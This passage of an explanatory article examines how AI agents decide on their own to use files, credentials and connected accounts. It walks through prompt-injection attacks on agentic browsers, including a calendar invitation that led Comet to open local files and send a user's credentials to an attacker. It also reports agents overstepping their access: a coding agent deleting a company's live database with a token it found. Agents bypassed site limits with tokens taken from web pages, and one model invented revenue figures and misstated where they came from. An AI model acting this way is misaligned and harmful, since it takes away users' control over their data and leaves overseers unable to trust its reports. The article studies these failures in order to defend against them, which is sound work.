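# AI agents that decide for themselves when to use local files, credentials and connected tools

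## How browsers and operating systems ask for consent, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands or calling online services. People use agents to write code, book travel, sort email and fill in web forms. An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can navigate, click and type in sessions where the user is already logged in. Other agents run as programs on a laptop, often with much the same access to files and saved passwords as the person who started them.

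Most of this work involves things that belong to the user, so a person or program must decide whether the task needs a particular file, password or connected account (the access decision). Ordinary software mostly leaves this decision to the user, who gives explicit consent by taking an action that permits a stated access, such as choosing a file or answering a prompt. An agent can make the decision itself, based on its interpretation of what the user wanted. Whether that is safe depends on how much information the agent has when it decides, and on what stops a bad decision from taking effect.

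### What keeps a web page away from the disk

Browsers treat a web page as a program written by a stranger and restrict what it can do. The basic restriction is the same-origin policy. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) defines it as a rule that a script from one origin cannot read pages from another. An origin is the scheme (such as https), host name and port that a page comes from. Under this policy, a script on a recipe site cannot read the bank statement open in the next tab, even though the same browser is logged in to the bank.

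Browsers similarly restrict access to local files. In Chrome and Microsoft Edge, a web page cannot send the browser to an address on the user's disk or embed an image or script from the disk, and clicking a link to such an address does nothing visible, according to Eric Lawrence, an engineer who has worked at Microsoft and on Chrome (*Restrictions on File Urls*, text/plain, 2019, last updated June 2026). Browsers also limit what one local file can read from another, because a malicious page saved to the disk could otherwise read last year's tax return (Chromium Blog, 2008).

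Uploads need an exception, which the file picker provides. The page can show a button, but the browser opens the dialog, and the user finds and chooses the file. According to MDN's *&lt;input type="file"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers, a script cannot select a file itself. The browser also hides the file's real location so that a malicious page can't guess the user's folder structure.

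The browser also requires a click or key press before a page can open the file picker. text/plain (2020) lists what one such action allows a page to do, including opening a pop-up window, writing to the clipboard and asking the user for a file to upload. In Chrome this "user activation" lasts five seconds. Nguyen (2023), in a bug report for the WebKit browser engine, quotes the rule that an input event counts only if the browser has marked it as trusted. The browser doesn't mark events that a page's own script creates, so a page can't produce user activation with a simulated click. Lawrence still ranks the user-activation requirement among the weakest protections browsers have. A page can ask the user to hold down a key for an innocent-looking reason and then use the key press for something else.

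Browsers ask for permission site by site when websites want to use the camera, the microphone or the user's location. W3C's *Permissions* (2025), a draft from the web's main standards body, gives each permission one of three states: granted, denied, or "prompt", which works like a denial until the user answers. The draft also lets browsers consider implicit signals of the user's intent, so permission decisions could already involve some inference before AI agents arrived.

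Chromium's *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features*, a set of principles from the project behind Chrome, asks for direct, informed consent at the time of use. For files, it treats the picker as sufficient consent and advises developers against adding a separate permission prompt before it. This seems right, because by choosing a file the user both identifies it and authorizes access to only that file.

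### Permission at installation, permission at use, and grants that stay

Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* separates install-time permissions from runtime permissions, a distinction that matters a good deal for agents. An app declares install-time permissions in advance, the app store lists them, and the system grants them all when the user installs the app. Android reserves these for accesses that pose little risk. To use contacts, location or the microphone, an app has to ask while it is running, through a system dialog. Android tells developers to ask as late as they can, so that the reason for the prompt is obvious. For example, a messaging app should request the microphone only after the user has pressed "Send audio message".

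A user's answer to a runtime prompt can stay in effect after the first access. The Android Open Source Project describes a dialog that lets the user always allow an access, allow it while the app is in use, or deny it. Choosing "always" creates a standing grant, a permission given once that covers later accesses without another prompt. Under the W3C draft, a permission may last until the user closes the page, for a set time, or forever. Chromium's principles favour shorter grants for new and powerful features, and a site the user has not installed loses its access when they leave it.

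Standing permissions are tolerable in ordinary software because the user can roughly foresee how the program will use them. A map app with permanent access to location, for example, will use it to show the user's position. An AI agent composes new behaviour for every request, so the user is much less able to foresee what it will do with a standing permission.

### One payslip, attached twice

Suppose a tenant is applying for a flat online, and the form asks for proof of income. Without an agent, the upload goes like this:

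1. The tenant reads "proof of income" and decides that October's payslip will do.
2. They click "Choose file". The click counts as user activation, and the browser opens the picker.
3. They open the documents folder, pass over the tax returns and a letter from the hospital, and select the payslip.
4. They check the file name beside the button and submit the form.

The consent happens in step 3. The website receives one file and learns nothing about the others.

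Now suppose the tenant has given an agent access to the browser and the documents folder, types "finish my application" without naming a file, and steps away. The agent finds the empty field, infers that the landlord wants evidence of salary, searches the folder, perhaps opens several files to see which one fits, attaches its choice and submits. At step 1, the agent's interpretation of the form replaces the tenant's decision, and at step 3 the agent acts on that interpretation to access a document. The landlord may see no difference between this upload and the one the tenant made personally.

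Arguably, the tenant did consent, in a loose way. Someone who gives an assistant a folder of documents and a half-finished application presumably expects it to attach a payslip, and the agent will often pick the file that the tenant would have picked. But the picker protected the tenant from wrong guesses, because no file left the disk until the tenant selected it. That was a hard boundary, a limit that ordinary code enforces regardless of what anyone infers. Once the tenant grants access to the whole folder, only a soft boundary, one that depends on a model's judgement or compliance, keeps the hospital letter from the landlord.

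The agent may also read more than it uploads. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains that agentic browsers keep a history of what the agent has seen, so data from one page can remain available after the agent moves to another. The agent could carry a salary figure from an employer's portal to an unrelated site without any script reading data across origins. An agent also does not always need the file picker, since Perplexity's browser Comet could open local files on its own.

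### Why a click no longer proves consent

Browsers accept a click as evidence of intent because, for most of their history, a click that didn't come from a page's script came from a person. Agents can now make such clicks too. *Browsers shipped a security model for humans*, a blog post by Arthur, argues that an agent's clicks reach the browser through the operating system's input channel and look the same as the user's, so the browser can detect a click but not who made it. This is one person's argument, but it fits the activation rule. The trusted mark separates real input from events that a page's script made up, so clicks from an agent working outside the page are marked as trusted.

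The software that runs an AI agent can answer a permission prompt meant for the user. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested agents on a site that asked for the user's location, and the tasks at first failed completely because the agents could not operate the browser's own dialog. Browser Use, a framework for building such agents, got past this by approving location requests in advance, so the prompt never appeared. OpenAI's agent Operator rejected the request automatically. Operator did stop for confirmation at logins and purchases, so designers can leave at least some of these decisions to the user.

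### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out a list of security design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces for a university course in *Principles*. One is least privilege, which means that every program should hold only the access its present job requires. Their main argument for it was that it limits damage, because a program that errs can misuse only the access it holds. Two others are that a system should refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted, and that it should check every access to every object. The file picker satisfies all three principles for the payslip. An agent with access to the whole documents folder holds far more than the job needs, and a check on each file in the folder will pass every time.

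The other idea comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file and the billing records were lost.

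Hardy concluded that the compiler had some authority from its operators and some from the user, and no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there could be legitimate. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler extra permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so that whoever names a file for the compiler must also hold the right to it. The file picker comes close to this in practice.

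With an agent, the authority to act and the choice of what to act on can again come from different sources. The authority comes from the logged-in session or the folder grant, while the name of the thing to act on can come from a web page. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) calls an agentic browser "a textbook confused deputy" for this reason. The usual attack is prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page, document or email steers the agent that reads it away from what its user asked.

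Hossen tested whether text planted on a web page could make agents take actions the user had not authorized. The agents, built on Browser Use and running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, worked for a simulated signed-in user. A page they had to read for the task contained a short note that presented an extra step as part of the workflow. In some runs the step was to approve a third party's access to the account, and in others it was to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs. They never attempted it in the 92 control runs, where the note was harmless.

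Hossen then tried two defences. The first was an instruction telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize a grant, but 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. The second was a check on the server that compared each request with what the user's task had named before the agent started. The agents still sent the bad request in all 70 runs, and the server rejected every one. The server allowed all 73 requests in control runs where the user's task did name the action.

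The 73 out of 73 result calls for some caution because it came from Hossen's own test server, which had no login and no extra confirmation at the approval step, and stronger models may well resist better. When the user's task named one account and the page asked for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong one in 5 of 5 runs and GPT-5.5 never did. But a limit that holds only for some models is a soft boundary, and the server check didn't depend on the model.

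### Why asking earlier, or more often, does not solve it

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither kind of permission system used on phones suits AI agents. Install-time permission only works if someone can list the needed resources in advance, but an agent discovers what it needs as it goes, from a tool's reply or the next page of a form. The rental application might require a payslip on page one, the previous landlord's address from an old email on page two, and bank details on page three. Neither the tenant nor the agent's developer knew this at the start.

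Runtime prompts can handle needs that nobody anticipated, but they suit programs that need only a few sensitive things. An agent may need many for a single request, and Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, note that one instruction can set off a long chain of dependent actions. If the tenant has to stay and answer a question for each document, email and account number, the agent saves them little effort over filling in the form themselves. People who see many prompts also tend to approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts.

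The remaining option is a broad standing grant, and Wu and colleagues observe that developers often give agents unrestrained access. One practical reason is that an agent can only use a file or tool it knows about, but such broad access gives up least privilege. Narrowing the grant by hand is hard on a desktop computer. Alpert (2025) complains in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that there is no good way to allow everything except the password manager, the bank and a few files of secret keys. Wu and colleagues still see a place for install-time permission in the one-time step of connecting an agent to an outside account. That permission determines which service the agent can reach, but not which of the user's emails or documents a given task needs.

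### Four ways to get an access decision wrong

When an agent decides for itself, it matters why its decisions go wrong. Anthropic distinguishes four causes, and the rental application can illustrate each.

In an overeager action, the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user authorized, with no attacker involved. For example, if the landlord wants three months of payslips and the folder holds only one, the agent might find a saved password for the employer's payroll site, log in and download the other two. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens (secret strings that let whoever holds them use a service). Such actions are hard to detect because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving. *Machine-Readable Ads*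 found similar behavior with purchases in 2025. When a subscription would make a task easier, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each bought one in 10 out of 10 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 7. Those models are old now, but agents can still make a task easier by buying something the user didn't authorize.

An honest mistake is an error about the facts. For example, the agent attaches a partner's payslip because the file name looked right. Similarly, an agent in Anthropic's log responded to "cancel my job" by trying to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. Wu and colleagues trace some of these errors to vague wording. If a tool requests "relevant" user data without specifying what that includes, the model has to guess and may share too much.

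In a prompt injection attack, an outsider causes the wrong choice by planting instructions in text the agent reads. The application page, or a document the agent opens along the way, may contain an instruction to attach the tax returns as well. The folder permission doesn't prevent this, because the agent has legitimate access to the tax returns.

The last cause is an agent pursuing its own goal, for instance by keeping copies of the tenant's documents for a purpose nobody gave it. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this behavior in practice, though it tests each new model for it.

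Anthropic's answer to all four is to block the action, whatever prompted it. That requires recognizing that the action is wrong, but Wu and colleagues describe disagreements in which it may not look wrong. The agent can understand the task correctly, fetch accurate data, and still do something its user objects to. For example, someone booking a flight may prefer to type in the departure city rather than let an agent take it from the phone's GPS, and an agent that has never been told this has no particular reason to ask.

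## Perplexity Comet: an agent that decided to open local files

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the agentic browser Comet. Until early 2026, Comet's agent could open files on the user's disk without the file picker, and it could decide for itself when a task called for that. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published on 3 March 2026, the security researcher Stav Cohen showed Comet opening a private file and sending its contents to an outside server after a user asked it to accept a meeting.

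Zenity Labs belongs to Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in alarming results. This result still seems solid because, by Zenity Labs' account, Perplexity reproduced the attack, classified it as critical and changed the browser.

### The same access, with a different trigger

Comet runs on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Like Chrome, it displays the folders on a computer if the user types an address starting with file:// into the address bar. Chromium stops websites from sending the browser to such addresses but lets the user open them, since a user who types one presumably wants to see the folder.

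Cohen opened one of these addresses in Comet and saw the same listing any browser would show. He then told the agent to open the address, and it did, moving from folder to folder. Zenity Labs did not count this as a flaw, because the user had asked for it.

Nothing limited Comet's agent to opening local files only when the user asked for them. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told The Register that Perplexity had not restricted what the agent could reach in the file system, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. An ordinary browser opens local files only when the user navigates to them, but Comet's agent could decide that a task required them. The only protection was a soft boundary, the agent's own interpretation of what the user wanted.

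### From a meeting invitation to a private file

Cohen set up two Google accounts, one for an attacker and one for a victim, and put a file of dummy credentials on the victim's computer. The attacker's account sent the victim a calendar invitation containing ordinary meeting details and, further down, instructions for the agent. The victim then asked Comet to accept the meeting. Zenity Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim did nothing after that request.

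The attack involved a chain of decisions, most of which a conventional browser would have left to a person:

1. **Accepting the meeting.** The user decided this. In a conventional browser they would have clicked a button on the calendar page, and that would have been the end of it.
2. **Reading the invitation.** The agent read the whole description, including the planted instructions. A conventional browser would have displayed the same text without acting on it, so a person would have had to read the instructions and choose to follow them.
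3. **Visiting an outside site.** The planted text presented this visit as part of accepting the meeting, and the agent opened the site. A conventional browser would have needed the user to click a link or type the address.
4. **Opening local folders.** The site directed the agent to an address on the user's own disk, and the agent went there. Chrome blocks such links on websites, so the user would have had to enter the address personally.
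5. **Reading a file.** The agent searched the folders, picked out the file of credentials and opened it. A person using a conventional browser would have had to find and open the file, and the outside site still could not have read it. To give the site the contents, they would have had to select the file in the picker or copy out the text.
6. **Sending the contents out.** The agent requested a page from the attacker's server and included the file's contents in the request. A person would have had to paste the contents somewhere and send them, or submit the file as an upload.

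The user made only the first of these decisions. The agent made the others, using information that the attacker had partly written. A person might easily have taken step 3 too, since people often click links in meeting invitations. A person is much less likely to take steps 4 to 6 by accident, and those were the steps that took the file off the disk.

The attack did not need a conventional software bug. Comet's agent could open an address directly, as a person does from the address bar, so a rule about links on web pages was not enough to contain it. The last step looked like ordinary browsing because every page request sends some data to a server. In one version of the demonstration, Comet showed a warning only after it had sent the data. When the agent worked in the background, Comet showed no warning.

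Zenity Labs does not give a success rate. Cohen refined the planted text against the test account until it worked reliably with many different ordinary requests. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible, but provides little evidence of how often a less patient attacker's first attempt would have worked. A real attacker could practise the same way on their own copy of Comet, then send the victim a single invitation. Zenity Labs points out that this practice is conspicuous, so the browser's maker might notice it.

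### Intent collision

Zenity Labs calls this "intent collision". The agent merges a harmless request from the user with instructions from untrusted content, and it cannot reliably tell which parts came from whom. In this case, its plan for accepting a meeting grew to include a website, a folder and a file, and it treated each as a step towards what the user had asked for.

A blunt instruction on a web page telling an agent to open the user's files is fairly easy to detect. Cohen aimed to make file access look like a normal intermediate step. Hossen's planted notes worked similarly. Intent collision is probably a description of how a successful prompt injection works rather than a separate kind of attack.

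Whether the task needs a file is a poor test for granting access to it. After a collision, the agent will conclude that the task does need the file, because the attacker has changed what the task appears to be. To decide correctly, the agent would have to track who asked for each step. Hardy's compiler had much the same problem, since it could not separate its operators' authority from its user's.

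A strict comparison with the user's original request would have stopped the Comet attack at step 4, because "Accept this meeting" doesn't mention files. A check of this kind protected Hossen's test server. But people use agents partly so that they can leave steps out of their requests. The tenant who typed "finish my application" didn't mention a payslip, and a strict comparison would have blocked the upload they wanted. For such a check to work more generally, someone has to decide beforehand what kinds of access each task may include.

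### Four months of repairs

Zenity Labs reported the problem to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. On 21 November Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports, changed the problem's severity rating to P1. On 4 December Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability and said it was working on a fix. It issued the fix on 23 January 2026.

Four days later Zenity Labs confirmed that the agent could no longer use the type of address in the original attack. It also found that another type of address still gave access to the same files. Perplexity began working on this the same day, and Zenity Labs extended its deadline for publishing from 90 to 120 days. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that it worked, 114 days after the first report.

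Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a technical study of the browser, explains how the repair works. To act in the browser, the model on Perplexity's servers sends a command to an extension (a small program added to the browser), which carries it out on the user's computer. Before the extension acts, ordinary code checks the address involved. The code refuses local file addresses, some document types, and the browser's internal pages for settings and saved passwords. It also refuses any site that Perplexity or the user has blocked.

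This is a hard boundary because the check runs after the model has made its decision and doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Even if an attacker convinces the agent that a meeting requires a file from the disk, the extension will refuse to open it. Users can still open local files by hand, but they can no longer have Comet's agent browse a local folder, even if they explicitly ask it to. That seems a small loss compared with the risk.

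Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, reports that the company got around the block twice. Its March timeline includes only one of these bypasses, so the other presumably came after the repair of 13 February. It again involved a variation in how the address was written. Zenity says it disclosed this bypass to Perplexity too, but gives no date and doesn't mention a repair.

So a hard boundary can fail, but it fails differently from a soft one. Both bypasses happened because the code did not recognise certain addresses as leading to local files, and the model had no part in either. Engineers can reproduce such an error, correct it and test the correction, which is much harder to do with a model's susceptibility to persuasion. The errors also suggest a weakness in the design, because Comet's check lets the agent open any address that the code doesn't recognise as forbidden. This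 reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default, and it means that developers have to anticipate every form a forbidden address can take.

Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. Zenity Labs calls this a useful step but a soft boundary, because the agent has to recognise an action as sensitive before it asks, and intent collision makes the action look routine. If the agent does ask, the user may know only that they wanted to accept a meeting and that Comet needs approval for one more step. Approval fatigue makes them more likely to agree without checking. The confirmation step could still complement the block on file access by catching some of the actions that no block covers.

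### PleaseFix: the same weakness in other browsers

Zenity calls its attacks on Comet PerplexedBrowser and the wider class of attacks PleaseFix. The name PleaseFix comes from ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades a person to paste a harmful command into their computer. In a PleaseFix attack, the agent carries out the harmful action instead of the person. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026: Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Some of the companies issued fixes, while others argued the behaviour was intended.

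One of these attacks could get around the file block. Developers often run programs on their own computers and control them through a browser page. Zenity showed that Comet's agent could reach such programs and use them to give an attacker full control of the machine. The attacker could then read the user's files without opening a file address in the browser. The attack only works on computers that run suitable programs, and most people's do not.

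A University of Washington team that studied seven agentic browsers also found conditions under which attackers could get around the same-origin policy in Comet and three others.

"This is not a bug," Bargury said in Zenity's press release, calling it an inherent vulnerability of agentic systems. OpenAI holds a fairly similar view. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* quotes OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection in agentic browsers is "unlikely to ever" be fully solved, though the company added that developers could reduce the danger. Repairs can still help. Perplexity's block stopped the original attack without making the model any better at recognising planted instructions, and Zenity itself argues that boundaries enforced by code work better than training the model.

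### An unlocked password manager in the same browser

The agent could reach more than files. A companion post in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* research, published the same day, covers 1Password, a password manager that keeps a user's logins in an encrypted vault and fills them in through a browser extension.

Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership in September 2025. 1Password told customers that in Comet "credentials stay private, even when engaging with AI features". Some customers were uneasy, and staff replied on the company's forum, 1Password Community (2025), that Comet used the same extension as other browsers, with no special integration that exposed additional data. That was presumably true, but in Comet an AI agent could operate the browser as well as the user.

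1Password's main defences are designed to keep outsiders from getting in. To sign in on a new device, a person needs both the account password and a Secret Key, a code generated on the user's own device that 1Password cannot recover. But once the user has unlocked the browser extension, neither has to be entered again in that browser. In the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, an unlocked extension signed the browser in to the 1Password website automatically and stayed unlocked for up to eight hours, both by default.

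This standing grant is fairly sensible in an ordinary browser, where it saves the user from typing a long password many times a day. In Comet, for up to eight hours, it let the agent access the vault whenever the agent decided a task required it.

Cohen again started from a calendar invitation and a request to deal with the meeting. In the first demonstration, the agent went to the vault on the 1Password website, opened a stored login, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker along with the username. In the second, it changed the 1Password account's password, collected the Secret Key and email address, and sent both to the attacker, who then had everything needed to take over the account and all the logins inside it. Comet told the user that it had completed the original task.

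Zenity Labs reported this to both companies on 3 November 2025. On 24 November, 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. Its public advisory, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), describes an "ecosystem-level risk". It says that the attack did not break the encryption or bypass a security control, because the extension did only what a signed-in user could do. It adds that the extension still fills a login only on the website saved with it, gives access to one item at a time, and does nothing while locked.

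This all appears accurate, but most of these limits do not help against the attack Cohen demonstrated. The agent read the password on 1Password's own website, so it never had to fill in the stored login on the wrong site. The lack of a bulk export matters less if the attacker can take over the account and open the whole vault. It is fair to place the root cause in Comet, which let a stranger's text direct a signed-in browser. But 1Password signed users in automatically by default, which removed a step that would have required the user to act.

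Both companies then added safeguards. Zenity Labs assessed these along with some existing protections, and their effects differ between the two attacks:

| Safeguard | Stops the agent from reading a stored login? | Stops the account takeover? | Who has to set it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password: turn off automatic sign-in and turn on "Ask before filling" | Yes, with both settings changed | Yes, with both settings changed | User or employer |
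| 1Password: require a further proof of identity at login | No | Yes, because the new password alone is not enough | User or employer |
| Single sign-on, with an administrator's approval for password changes | No | Yes | Employer |
| Comet: bar the agent from the 1Password website | Yes | Yes | User or employer |
| Comet: better detection of planted instructions | Sometimes | Sometimes | Nobody, since Perplexity applies it |
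| Comet: stricter confirmation of sensitive actions | Sometimes | Sometimes | Nobody, since Perplexity applies it |

The safeguards that would reliably have stopped both attacks were off by default. In March 2026, 1Password still defaulted to automatic sign-in and the long unlock period, and Comet users had to add each sensitive site to the block list themselves. Comet's built-in check keeps the agent away from the browser's own page of saved passwords. It does not cover the 1Password vault, which holds much the same information, because the vault is an ordinary website.

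Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest of Perplexity's three measures, and Chrome also limits its agent by site. A site block is crude because it prevents legitimate uses of a site as well as dangerous ones. This hardly matters for a password vault, since few tasks require an agent to browse one. Blocking an email site would matter much more to someone who wants help with email.

1Password's software displays the "Ask before filling" prompt in a pop-up that the agent cannot see. Unlike with Comet's own confirmation step, the agent doesn't decide whether the prompt appears, and misleading the agent doesn't let an attacker answer it. The user can still approve something they shouldn't.

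### Letting another program fill in the password

Users who still want an agent to log in to things can use credential brokering, in which a separate program fills in the password and the model never sees it. 1Password introduced its version, Secure Agentic Autofill, in October 2025. One of the company's stated principles is that raw credentials should never enter the model's context, the text the model works from. This matters because in the Comet attack, a single page request was enough to send a password out once it was in the agent's context.

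According to Copes in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, 1Password for Claude launched in July 2026 as the first consumer product to use this feature. It works with Anthropic's agent in the Chrome browser. Copes counts two password managers that now offer brokering.

The user first pairs the Claude desktop app with the 1Password desktop app, which verifies that the requesting program is Claude. When Claude reaches a login page during a task, it requests a login and can attach a short reason. 1Password treats the request as untrusted and uses it only to find matching logins and show the user what Claude asked for. The prompt appears in the 1Password desktop app, outside the web page. The user can approve the suggested login, choose a different one or refuse.

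If the user approves and the page matches the website saved with the login, the 1Password extension fills in the login. Claude stops reading the page while this happens. The extension submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again. Claude learns the login's title, username and saved websites, and whether the attempt succeeded. One-time codes work the same way, but passkeys (a replacement for passwords) do not work yet, and websites that use a "Sign in with Google" button may not either.

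This arrangement returns much of the access decision to the user. The agent decides that the task needs a login, the user chooses which one to supply, if any, and ordinary code carries out the choice. As with the file picker, the user selects one item and authorizes its use in the same step. The extension also removes its own buttons and suggestions from any tab that Claude controls, so the agent cannot use them to reach another login.

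1Password releases the chosen login to a single agent session and discards it when the task ends, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. Each new session requires a new permission prompt. This access is much narrower than in Comet, where the unlocked extension let the agent access the whole vault for up to eight hours.

1Password lists some risks that remain during the login, including malicious software already running on the user's computer and scripts on the destination website, which receives the password as it would from any visitor. A compromised Claude app could also make misleading requests, though the user would still have to approve each one. Brokering only keeps a password secret if the agent has no other way to see it. An agent that can open the vault's web page in a signed-in session, as Comet's could, can get passwords without going through the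 broker.

The larger limitation concerns what the agent can do after it logs in. 1Password states that its guarantees cover how it stores, approves and fills in credentials, and that the agent's behaviour inside the account depends on the agent product's safeguards. If the tenant from the rental application approves an email login so that the agent can find a previous landlord's address, that login also lets the agent read every message in the mailbox, send new ones and change the forwarding settings. An access token that permits more than the task needs creates the same problem, however well a program hides the token.

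Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome began with one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox. Zenity reports that the agent copied the victim's Gmail and shared their whole Google Drive with the attacker, even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. The attack then used the services' own password resets to take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. Hiding the old passwords from the agent would not have prevented these takeovers, because it could use the mailbox to set new ones.

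## PocketOS: an agent that found a credential and used it

On 24 April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database and backups. The small company makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. The agent had hit an obstacle during a routine job, found an access token in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to delete the data. No attacker was involved, unlike in the attacks on Comet, which needed someone to plant instructions.

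The agent came from Cursor, an AI coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. Most of the public evidence comes from two parties with reputations at stake. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, when he thought three months of data were gone. Railway published its account a few days later in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

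### Two accounts and a confession

By Crane's account, the agent was working in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found a token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, which programs use to send commands to the service. The request took nine seconds and deleted the production volume, which served real customers.

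Railway's account, written by Abdelwahab, confirms that its API received a valid request, made with a long-lived token from the user's machine, and carried it out as it would have for any script. He also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway presumably relied on Crane for that, since its servers would have received the request but no information about the agent's task.

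The only evidence of why the agent deleted the volume is its own explanation. When Crane asked it afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and should have asked first. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which is not wholly reliable. A language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation from the record of the session, and that explanation need not match what led to the action. A full log would show whether the agent had opened the documentation, but Crane's post contains only the deletion request and the later explanation. The wrong guess about staging is believable, because nothing suggests that the agent meant to delete live data, but it is the least well supported part of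 the story.

The agent also said it had violated every principle it was given. The clearest rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, but a sensible reader would extend the rule to cover it, as the agent did afterwards. This shows how much a written instruction depends on the model's interpretation of it.

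PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them. On Monday 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

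### "Didn't give it access, it found it"

Some readers told Crane that he had allowed the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, as quoted by Information Age. He and his critics meant different things by access. Crane had never given the agent the token for this job, but the agent could read the file containing it and the token worked for anyone who sent it, so the agent technically had access from the start.

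The agent therefore made the access decision itself, with poor information. It could see that a file contained a token and find out whether the token worked, but it couldn't tell from this what PocketOS had created the token for, or whether Crane would want it used on a storage problem. The agent treated finding the token as enough reason to use it, whereas a new employee who found a colleague's password on a sticky note would probably realise that they should ask first.

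The agent acted overeagerly and, if its own account is right, also made an honest mistake about which environment the volume belonged to. The mistake caused most of the harm. But the agent would have exceeded its authority even if the volume had held only test data, since nobody had asked it to delete anything or to use a token from elsewhere.

Other agents have behaved similarly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups incidents into four categories, one of which is working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives two examples, both involving Claude Mythos 5. In an evaluation, the model took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, then queried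 the map's server directly. In internal use, it took a token that a state agency's dashboard gives every visitor and used it to query a database without paying. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to persistence, meaning that Claude looked for a way past an obstacle when it should have given up on the task.

Anthropic says that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The tokens were also much less private than Crane's, because the websites were already sending them to visitors. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes a closer parallel, which occurred at OpenAI in May 2026. An internal model looking for revenue figures tried API keys that other people had left in public code repositories. One key worked, but it gave access only to descriptive information about the data. The model then invented the figures and claimed that they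 came from the site it had been asked to use. OpenAI says that such reports describe individual cases and do not measure how often the behaviour occurs. They still suggest that the problem at PocketOS is not peculiar to one product. Anthropic's auto mode for its own coding agent has a rule against searching for credentials, but Crane's agent was running in Cursor.

### How one request could do so much

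The agent's decision was bad, but it took three weaknesses at Railway to turn it into the loss of a company's data.

The first was the token's scope, meaning what it lets its holder do. Crane says that every Railway token was "effectively root", with no limit by operation, environment or resource, and that the page for creating one did not warn of this. Abdelwahab disagrees. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. It also supported OAuth, a standard that lets users grant specific permissions to outside apps. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice was not obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

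Abdelwahab seems to be right that tokens could be limited by environment, and Crane that they could not be limited by operation. The account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions no setting that limits what they can do there. If there was none, even the narrowest token PocketOS could have chosen for managing the live service's domains could probably also have deleted that service's volume.

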